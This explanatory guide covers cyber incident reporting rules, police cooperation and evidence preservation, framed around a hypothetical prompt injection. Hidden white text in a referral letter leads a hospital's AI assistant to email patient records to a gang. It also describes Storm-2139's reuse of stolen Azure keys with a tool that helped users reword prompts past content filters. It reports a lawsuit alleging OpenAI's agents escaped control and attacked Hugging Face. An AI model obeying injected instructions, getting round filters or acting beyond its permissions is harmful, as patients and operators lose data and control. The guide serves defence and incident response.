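| Information technology | 15 | 7 |
| Healthcare | 17 | 4 |
| Energy | 19 | 2 |
| Communications | 8 | 1 |

No company has to obey all 48 rules. Many of the transport rules cover only one kind of transport, and different regulators supervise different kinds of bank. An American hospital would have to consider at most the four healthcare rules and a few that apply to more than one sector.

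The GAO is right to call the requirements only "potentially" duplicative, because it sorted the rules by the type of report they require and did not measure how often one incident produced several reports or how long these took to write. It also acknowledges that other analysts might sort some rules differently. Company representatives on its earlier panels said that reporting to several agencies left them less time to respond to the incident. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that a later panel told the GAO much the same. The post describes a utility that may have to report one incident to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. The panelists have first-hand experience of the problem, but they would also benefit from lighter rules.

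The government has tried for years to make the reporting rules consistent, with little progress. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security made eight recommendations, including a common definition of a reportable incident and common deadlines. By May 2026 it hadn't reported any progress on them. A forum of regulators studying the issue had not been active since late 2024. The White House cyber office, which leads this work, didn't answer questions from the Government Accountability Office.

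CIRCIA could increase or reduce the duplication. It adds another 72-hour report, but under the proposed rule CISA could accept a substantially similar report that a company has already sent to another agency, if the two agencies have agreed to share reports. Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The outcome will depend on how many sharing agreements exist when the rule takes effect.

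### The EU's plan for a single entry point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed one online portal for incident reports under several EU laws. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many", meaning that a company would fill in one form and the portal would send the information to each authority entitled to it. ENISA would run the portal, which would cover the GDPR, NIS2, DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

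A shared portal would simplify filing reports more than deciding whether to file them. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, another law firm's analysis, explains that the proposal keeps the existing NIS2 thresholds, deadlines and recipients. The hospital group would still have to decide whether the theft was significant under NIS2 and posed a risk under the GDPR. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) therefore asked for further changes, including a single reporting template, matching deadlines and a portal that also covers the AI Act.

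The Commission did propose one larger change to the GDPR itself. Organisations would have 96 hours instead of 72 to notify the authority of a breach, and would have to do so only if the breach was likely to cause a high risk. The hospital group would still have to report the theft, but would no longer have to report a single appointment reminder sent to the wrong patient, unless the reminder revealed something sensitive.

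National governments disliked the idea of a central portal. In the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden argued that it would add complexity. Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several also saw a risk to national security. The security concern is reasonable, because a portal that receives reports from hospitals, banks and power companies across Europe would hold descriptions of unrepaired weaknesses, and spies would try hard to get in. The complexity argument is less convincing for a company that works in ten countries, which may need to use ten portals if there is no central one.

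The governments agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they want an entry point in each country and an EU-level information point. Negotiations will start once the European Parliament has settled its own position. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) noted on 3 November that no duty had changed yet, so operators still have to meet every existing deadline.

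A national entry point would serve the hospital group almost as well as a European one, because both authorities the group reports to are German. It might even serve the group better if the staff who run the portal already know the country's hospitals. A bank with branches in several countries would gain much less from a national entry point.

### Whether the reports are worth the effort

The hospital group can estimate its own reporting costs. Suppose the early warning takes 2 hours of staff time, the 72-hour notification to the BSI 10 hours, the 72-hour notice to the data protection authority 12 hours and the final report 30 hours. At €60 an hour, the 54 hours cost €3,240, not counting lawyers or the letters to patients. If a common form halved the work on the two 72-hour notices, the group would save 11 hours, or €660.

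That total is small, but it understates the problem because some of those hours fall on Wednesday and Thursday, when the same four people are trying to find out whether the gang has left anything behind. The BSI's final report takes the most time but causes the least trouble, since the group can write it in December. Reforms meant to relieve victims should therefore shorten the early reports first and leave the detailed questions for later.

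In return, authorities can learn about attacks that victims would rather keep quiet. A company worried about its reputation might never volunteer that its assistant had disclosed medical records. Mandatory reports can also lead to published lessons for other companies. The ICO's account of the attack on Capita gave unusually exact figures about slow responses and understaffing, although it appeared more than two years after the attack.

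Authorities learn much less about attacks on AI in particular. The GDPR's list of required contents covers the people affected and the consequences, but not the attacker's technique. NIS2 requires indicators in the 72-hour notification, if the organisation has any, and the likely cause in the final report. If the hospital group wrote only "patient records sent to an unauthorised email address", its notice would cover the data protection authority's main questions, but an official who later searched for attacks on AI assistants would not find it. The group should therefore write "prompt injection" and the ATLAS number in the description, even if no question asks for them.

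American reports may become easier to compare. On 9 November CISA released a new form for recording whether an incident involved malware, deception, hacking or an insider, and for describing the attacker's behaviour in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK. Mascellino reports that CISA hopes to use it to connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated. The form's use of ATT&CK is another reason to record an ATT&CK number next to the ATLAS one.

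More reports won't help if nobody has time to read them. CISA's proposed rule would cover an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026). If each reported one incident every ten years, CISA's reduced staff would have to read about 87 reports a day. Companies that commented on the proposal warned that its broad definition would flood CISA with reports of minor incidents, according to a law firm's alert, Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). These companies would prefer fewer duties in any case, but the estimate of 87 reports a day supports their warning that CISA would be overloaded.

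Regulators would probably learn more from a narrower trigger with better questions than from a broad duty. Reporting forms could usefully include a box to tick if the attack was aimed at an AI system or passed through one, which would take a victim seconds. But duties that depend on an effect will always miss failed attempts. If 29 hospitals block the letter and one loses its records, the authorities will receive one mandatory report and may take the attack for an isolated case, unless some of the other 29 report voluntarily.

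## Working with police and prosecutors

The hospital group can meet every reporting deadline without prompting a search for the gang. The BSI helps victims and the data protection authority protects patients, but neither can arrest a suspect. The law doesn't generally require victims to call the police, so the group has to decide whether to do that too.

### What police can do that a cyber agency can't

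The gang had 4,000 patients' records sent to an outside mailbox, and the company that hosts it probably knows which network addresses logged in. The BSI can ask the company for help, but German police can get an order compelling it to hand over the login records. They may also be able to seize the mailbox before the gang has copied everything. In the United States, an investigator can require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days, renewable once, while a court considers a warrant.

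Police can also search homes, arrest people and work through foreign forces. *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (Krebs, 2026) describes a case that began with stolen cloud credentials, as many thefts of model access do, though it did not involve AI. In 2024, Connor Moucka and others used the credentials to take data from at least 165 customers of the storage company Snowflake. Canadian police arrested Moucka that October, and Canada extradited him in July 2025. He pleaded guilty about 21 months after his arrest. The US Department of Justice credits forces in Canada, Australia, Spain, Ukraine and Turkey with substantial help.

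Police might ask an operator to leave a stolen key working so that they can trace the thief, but the operator may not want to wait while the key's owner pays for every request. A reasonable compromise, if the provider agrees, is to move the real service to a new key and leave the old one active for a few days with a low spending cap. The hospital group shouldn't accept a similar request for its assistant, because that would leave patients' records exposed.

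Police may also ask the hospital group to keep an incident quiet. American health privacy law lets a hospital delay telling patients about it for as long as the police specify in writing, or for up to 30 days after a spoken request. European law is less exact, so the hospital group should get any such request in writing and show it to the data protection authority. The request doesn't by itself suspend regulators' deadlines.

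The operator may later be the one who wants secrecy, but a Traffic Light Protocol label doesn't bind a court, and the defence can normally see the evidence. In Germany, patients' lawyers may be able to see the file too. German police must investigate any crime they learn of, so the operator can't stop the case by changing its mind.

### Whom to call, and when

| Place | First contact | Who else may become involved |
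|---|---|---|
| United States | The nearest FBI field office, or the FBI's online Internet Crime Complaint Center | The Secret Service, for financial crime |
| United Kingdom | Report Fraud, which has a 24-hour line for businesses under attack; Police Scotland in Scotland | The National Crime Agency, for the most serious cases |
| European Union | The national or regional police; in Germany, the cybercrime contact point for companies (ZAC) at the state's criminal police office | Europol, which supports national forces but doesn't take victims' reports |

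The hospital group was right to switch off the assistant's email before it called anyone. It should never let a theft continue while it waits for an officer to call back. But if a step would destroy evidence or alert the attacker, and it can wait an hour, the group should call the police first. Such steps include wiping a server, answering a ransom demand, confronting an employee or announcing the attack. Staff also shouldn't log in to the gang's mailbox, even if they find the password, because that may be a crime.

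In Germany the group should sign a formal request for prosecution, a *Strafantrag*. Prosecutors generally need one for data theft unless they see a special public interest in the case.

### Preserving evidence from an AI system

The first task is to preserve evidence. Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft rents out OpenAI's models, stores prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen keys. It stores none for customers who turn off abuse monitoring with permission. Under those terms, the provider's copy of the prompts from 9 November could have been deleted by 9 December. The group has already asked the provider to preserve its records, and should also suspend automatic deletion of its own logs and then collect the following.

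| Evidence | What to save | What is easy to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Everything the model received, including the operator's standing instructions, attachments and retrieved records | Invisible characters and file properties, which a screenshot leaves out |
| Outputs | Each answer, with the provider's request number | Answers that the software discarded before trying again |
| Model version | The exact identifier in use that night | The version behind a label such as "latest", which may change within days |
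| Configuration | Randomness settings, filters, memory, permissions and the version of the application's code | Settings that staff change during the repair |
| Tool calls | The model's request, the result, and the mail server's own record | Calls that failed |
| Key use | Which key made each request, when, and from which address | The provider's side of the record |
| Times | Each system's time zone and any error in its clock | One hour: 23:12 in Germany in November is 22:12 in a log kept in universal time |

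Whoever exports a file should compute its hash at once, put the original on write-protected storage and work only on copies. If the hash still matches a year later, nobody has altered the file since the export. A matching hash doesn't prove the log was accurate in the first place, so the group should also keep the mail server's record, which the assistant's software didn't write.

A custody record shows who has handled each item. The hospital group's could begin like this.

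| Time on 10 November | Item | Person | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | Assistant's log for 9–10 November | First analyst | Exported it, recorded its hash and saved it to drive 1 |
| 08:40 | Referral letter, original file | First analyst | Copied it to drive 1 without opening it |
| 09:05 | Drive 1 | First analyst, second analyst | Made a working copy and locked the original in the safe |
| 14:30 | Drive 1 | Second analyst, police officer | Handed it over; both signed |

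The log contains patients' records as well as traces of the gang. Medical confidentiality still applies, so the group's lawyer should decide what the police need before the drive leaves the building. For most purposes, the number of records and the times of the emails will be enough.

### Why the model may not do it again

An investigator may want to see the attack repeated, but the group could give the same letter to the same assistant and find that it behaves normally. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and even with the randomness turned down, small differences in how the provider's computers process requests can change an answer. The provider may also have updated the model or its filters, and the assistant may retrieve different records than it did on the night of the attack.

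A failed replay is therefore weak evidence that the letter was harmless. Suppose the hidden passage works once in 20 attempts on average. One replay would fail 95% of the time, and 20 replays would all fail 36% of the time. The group would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once.

A better test gives an isolated copy of the assistant, loaded with invented records, the letter with and without the hidden passage. If the assistant tries to email records in 30 of 100 runs with the passage and in none of 100 runs without it, the passage is almost certainly the cause. The true rate without the passage could still be as high as about 3%, so the test can't completely rule out an ordinary malfunction.

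The original logs matter more than any replay because they record what happened that night. The assistant's own explanation is very weak evidence, since a model asked why it sent the emails will produce a plausible answer whether or not it is true. Prosecutors also have to prove what the attacker intended, and white text telling the assistant to send patients' records to an outside address is good evidence of that regardless of how the model behaves.

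### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

The best-documented legal action over stolen model access is a civil case. In late July 2024 Microsoft found that somebody was using customers' keys to make images that its rules forbid. It investigated and found that the keys had been stolen from customers that included several American companies. The complaint says Microsoft doesn't know exactly how the thieves got all the keys, but the company's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), published on the day of the filing, says they collected exposed credentials from public sources.

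The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-2139, used the stolen keys to sell access to Azure OpenAI. Customers typed requests into a program called de3u, which sent them to the group's server. The server attached a stolen key and forwarded the requests to Azure OpenAI as if they came from the key's owner. De3u also showed users when Microsoft's filter had rejected a prompt, which helped them find wording that would get through. Customers made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities.

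Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). It sued under laws against computer fraud, racketeering, trademark abuse and the bypassing of copyright protection. The civil suit let Microsoft act without waiting for a prosecutor, and the judge authorised it to seize a website that the group relied on. Such orders can also preserve evidence. In a 2026 case over two families of malicious software, Microsoft obtained an order directed at the companies that register internet domains. The order was meant to give Microsoft control of the criminals' domains or disable them, and to preserve their contents.

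After the filings became public on 10 January 2025, some members of Storm-2139 began to blame one another. Several emailed Microsoft's lawyers with names and links. Others published the lawyers' personal details, a risk for any company whose staff sign a complaint. On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the suspect in Illinois. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals, and it later wrote that its investigators were referring other people to police in the US and abroad.

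No arrest appears to have become public since then. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's operations, reports the seizure and says it cut off the group's income, but mentions no arrests. The list does report that police in Nigeria made arrests three months after Microsoft acted against the phishing service RaccoonO365, and that an Egyptian court sentenced members of another phishing group to two to three years in prison, 15 months after a seizure. Microsoft labels four of its operations since 2023 "AI abuse", and of those four entries, only the one on RaccoonO365 mentions an arrest.

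Microsoft describes the effect on Storm-2139 as a powerful deterrent. The quarrels among its members are fair evidence that the suit disrupted this group, but little evidence that it deterred other criminals. Schneier, in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, called the suit a positive move but doubted that it would matter in the end. The trade in AI access continued. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that the security company Pillar traced the campaign against exposed AI servers in December 2025 and January 2026 to a person using the alias "Hecker", who was also reselling access.

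Few operators could afford to copy Microsoft, whose staff and outside lawyers spent months on the case. But a hospital whose key was stolen could contribute its own request logs and ask whether the provider has referred the case to the police.

### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

Prosecutors have had more success with stolen AI secrets. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury took three hours to reach its verdict.

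In a second insider case, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a television in an executive meeting room. They worked out that somebody had installed it two days earlier, and camera footage showed an engineer near the room on several dates. The authorities arrested him nine days later, on 9 October. He has not been convicted.

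The alleged members of TeamPCP, the gang that claimed a series of attacks on software packages, took longer to reach court. *Zwei mutmaßlich zu TeamPCP gehörende Cyberkriminelle in Australien verhaftet* (heise online, 2026) links the gang to the attack on LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to AI models. Australian police charged two alleged members in August, after attacks that had compromised more than 1,000 organisations, according to *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026). Private researchers had traced one suspect through leaked passwords and an old gaming profile. Krebs, who wrote *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (2026), had known that suspect's name since June and was exchanging messages with him. One of the charges reported in *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) is failing to hand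 over device passwords, which a cyber agency couldn't have demanded.

The table adds two borderline cases. The US Department of Justice's *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* describes a man who stole cloud computing to mine cryptocurrency, much as others steal model access. The department's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) describes an alleged fraud committed with AI. SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026) reports that the accused often targeted companies' accounting departments.

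| Case | Charges | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of Google's AI secrets | Seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft | Convicted on all 14 |
| Recorder at OpenAI | Intercepting spoken communications, or trying to | Arrested in October 2026 |
| Alleged TeamPCP members | 14 offences between two men, including unauthorised modification of data and handling criminal proceeds | Charged in August 2026 |
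| Theft of $3.5 million in cloud computing | Wire fraud, among others | One year and one day in prison |
| $129 million fraud using AI impersonation | Indictment for defrauding companies | Three people arrested; charges announced in November 2026 |

None of these cases is based on prompt injection, and no conviction for it appears to have become public, perhaps partly for legal reasons. A thief who uses a stolen key has no permission to be in the system, but the gang that wrote the referral letter used an assistant that was open to patients and which itself had permission to read the records. German law on data theft requires the thief to overcome a protection against access, and a defence lawyer could argue that there was none. Prosecutors might do better with an extortion charge if the gang demands money for the records.

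The White House order of 2 June 2026, which also created the vulnerability clearinghouse, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcement against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. It cites existing laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, and creates no new offence. The instruction is aimed at crimes committed with AI, but it may also cover some attacks on AI systems, because it includes "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" for a criminal purpose. A gang that hijacks a hospital's AI assistant arguably does that, although the agent belongs to the victim.

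Criminal law is harder to apply if no person chose the target. A prosecutor using the federal computer intrusion law would generally have to show that somebody meant to break in or knew they were doing so. Negligence can be enough in some civil claims. California sued OpenAI after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack.

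### When the police ask the operator for data

Police may also want information about an operator's users. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act sets three levels of legal process for getting it from many online services.

| Process | What the police must show | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | That the information is relevant to an investigation | Basic account details, such as name, payment method and login times |
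| Court order | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to the investigation | Other account records, but not the content of messages |
| Search warrant | Probable cause to believe that the data is evidence of a crime | Content, including prompts, answers and uploaded files |

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act in 1986, so applying it to AI services takes some interpretation. An operator should insist on a warrant before disclosing users' conversations. It may disclose them without a warrant if it believes in good faith that an emergency puts someone in danger of death or serious injury.

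In the EU, a regulation on electronic evidence has applied since 18 August 2026. It lets authorities in one member state order many online service providers in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. Requests for content need a judge's approval. A German hospital has extra protection, because the law restricts the seizure of medical records and medical secrecy applies to police requests. An American warrant sent directly to the hospital generally isn't enough under the GDPR, and the request should come through an international agreement. American police might instead approach an American model provider, so the hospital group's contract should require the provider to tell the group about such requests whenever the law allows.

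Criminals sometimes send forged requests, often marked as emergencies. Staff should call back on a number they found themselves, send the request to one named lawyer, and release only what the order covers.

An operator that reports an attack on its system is a victim and mostly hands over the attacker's traces. Reporting a user who may hurt somebody is a different decision, because it discloses a private conversation, perhaps with a patient who is ill and has committed no crime. A model may also misclassify a dark joke or a line from a novel as a plan. A trained person should therefore read the conversation, and call the police at once if there is a credible and immediate danger. German law makes it a crime to fail to report credible knowledge of certain planned offences, including murder, with limited exceptions for doctors. For a patient who may harm only herself, a crisis team will often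 be a better first call than the police.

### Whether to report when arrests are rare

Official figures don't separate attacks on AI systems from other cybercrime. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office recorded about 131,000 cybercrime offences committed from within the country in 2024. Police identified a suspect in roughly a third of them, though that suspect may never face trial. The office counted more than 200,000 further offences committed from abroad or from an unknown place, for which a German arrest is much less likely. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime that year but doesn't publish the share that led to an arrest.

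The odds of an arrest depend heavily on who the attacker is. OpenAI's suspect worked in the building, while Storm-2139's named members lived in four countries. The hospital group doesn't know where its gang lives, so it should expect no arrest. If it reports the attack, though, the police might secure the mailbox, find other victims' records in it, or connect the letter to a gang they are already investigating. To secure the mailbox, they need the report within a month, because the login records may be gone after that.

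A police report would take perhaps a day of staff time, since the group has to preserve most of the evidence for the regulators anyway. The theft of 4,000 patients' records justifies that time. If someone steals a key and runs up a €200 bill, that justifies an online form at most, unless the provider says the same thief has robbed other customers. If a filter stops a hidden instruction and nobody loses anything, the group can warn the BSI, keep the letter and its log, and offer them to the police if a similar attack succeeds elsewhere.
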